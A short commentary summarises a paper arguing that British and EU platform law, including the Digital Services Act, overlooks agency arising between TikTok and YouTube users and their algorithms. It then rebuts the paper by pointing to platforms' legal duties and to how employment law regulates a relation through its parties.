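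*Beyond possessive agency*, a paper on TikTok and YouTube, criticises British and EU law, including the Digital Services Act, for treating agency as something that each party has by itself. It draws on the philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that the parties to an interaction don't exist as separate things before it. The paper argues that platforms generate a form of agency between users' actions and the algorithms, and that the law overlooks this agency because it treats platforms as neutral tools. It calls for laws that govern the relation between users and algorithms.

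The criticism is hard to reconcile with the largest platforms' legal duties, which would make little sense if the law regarded their feeds as neutral. The law can also regulate a relation without treating it as an actor. Employment law regulates the relation between a firm and its workers in detail, but it places its duties on the firm and the workers. If the Commission ordered the agency in between TikTok and its users to stop promoting diet videos to teenagers, only the company's staff could change the ranking to comply.
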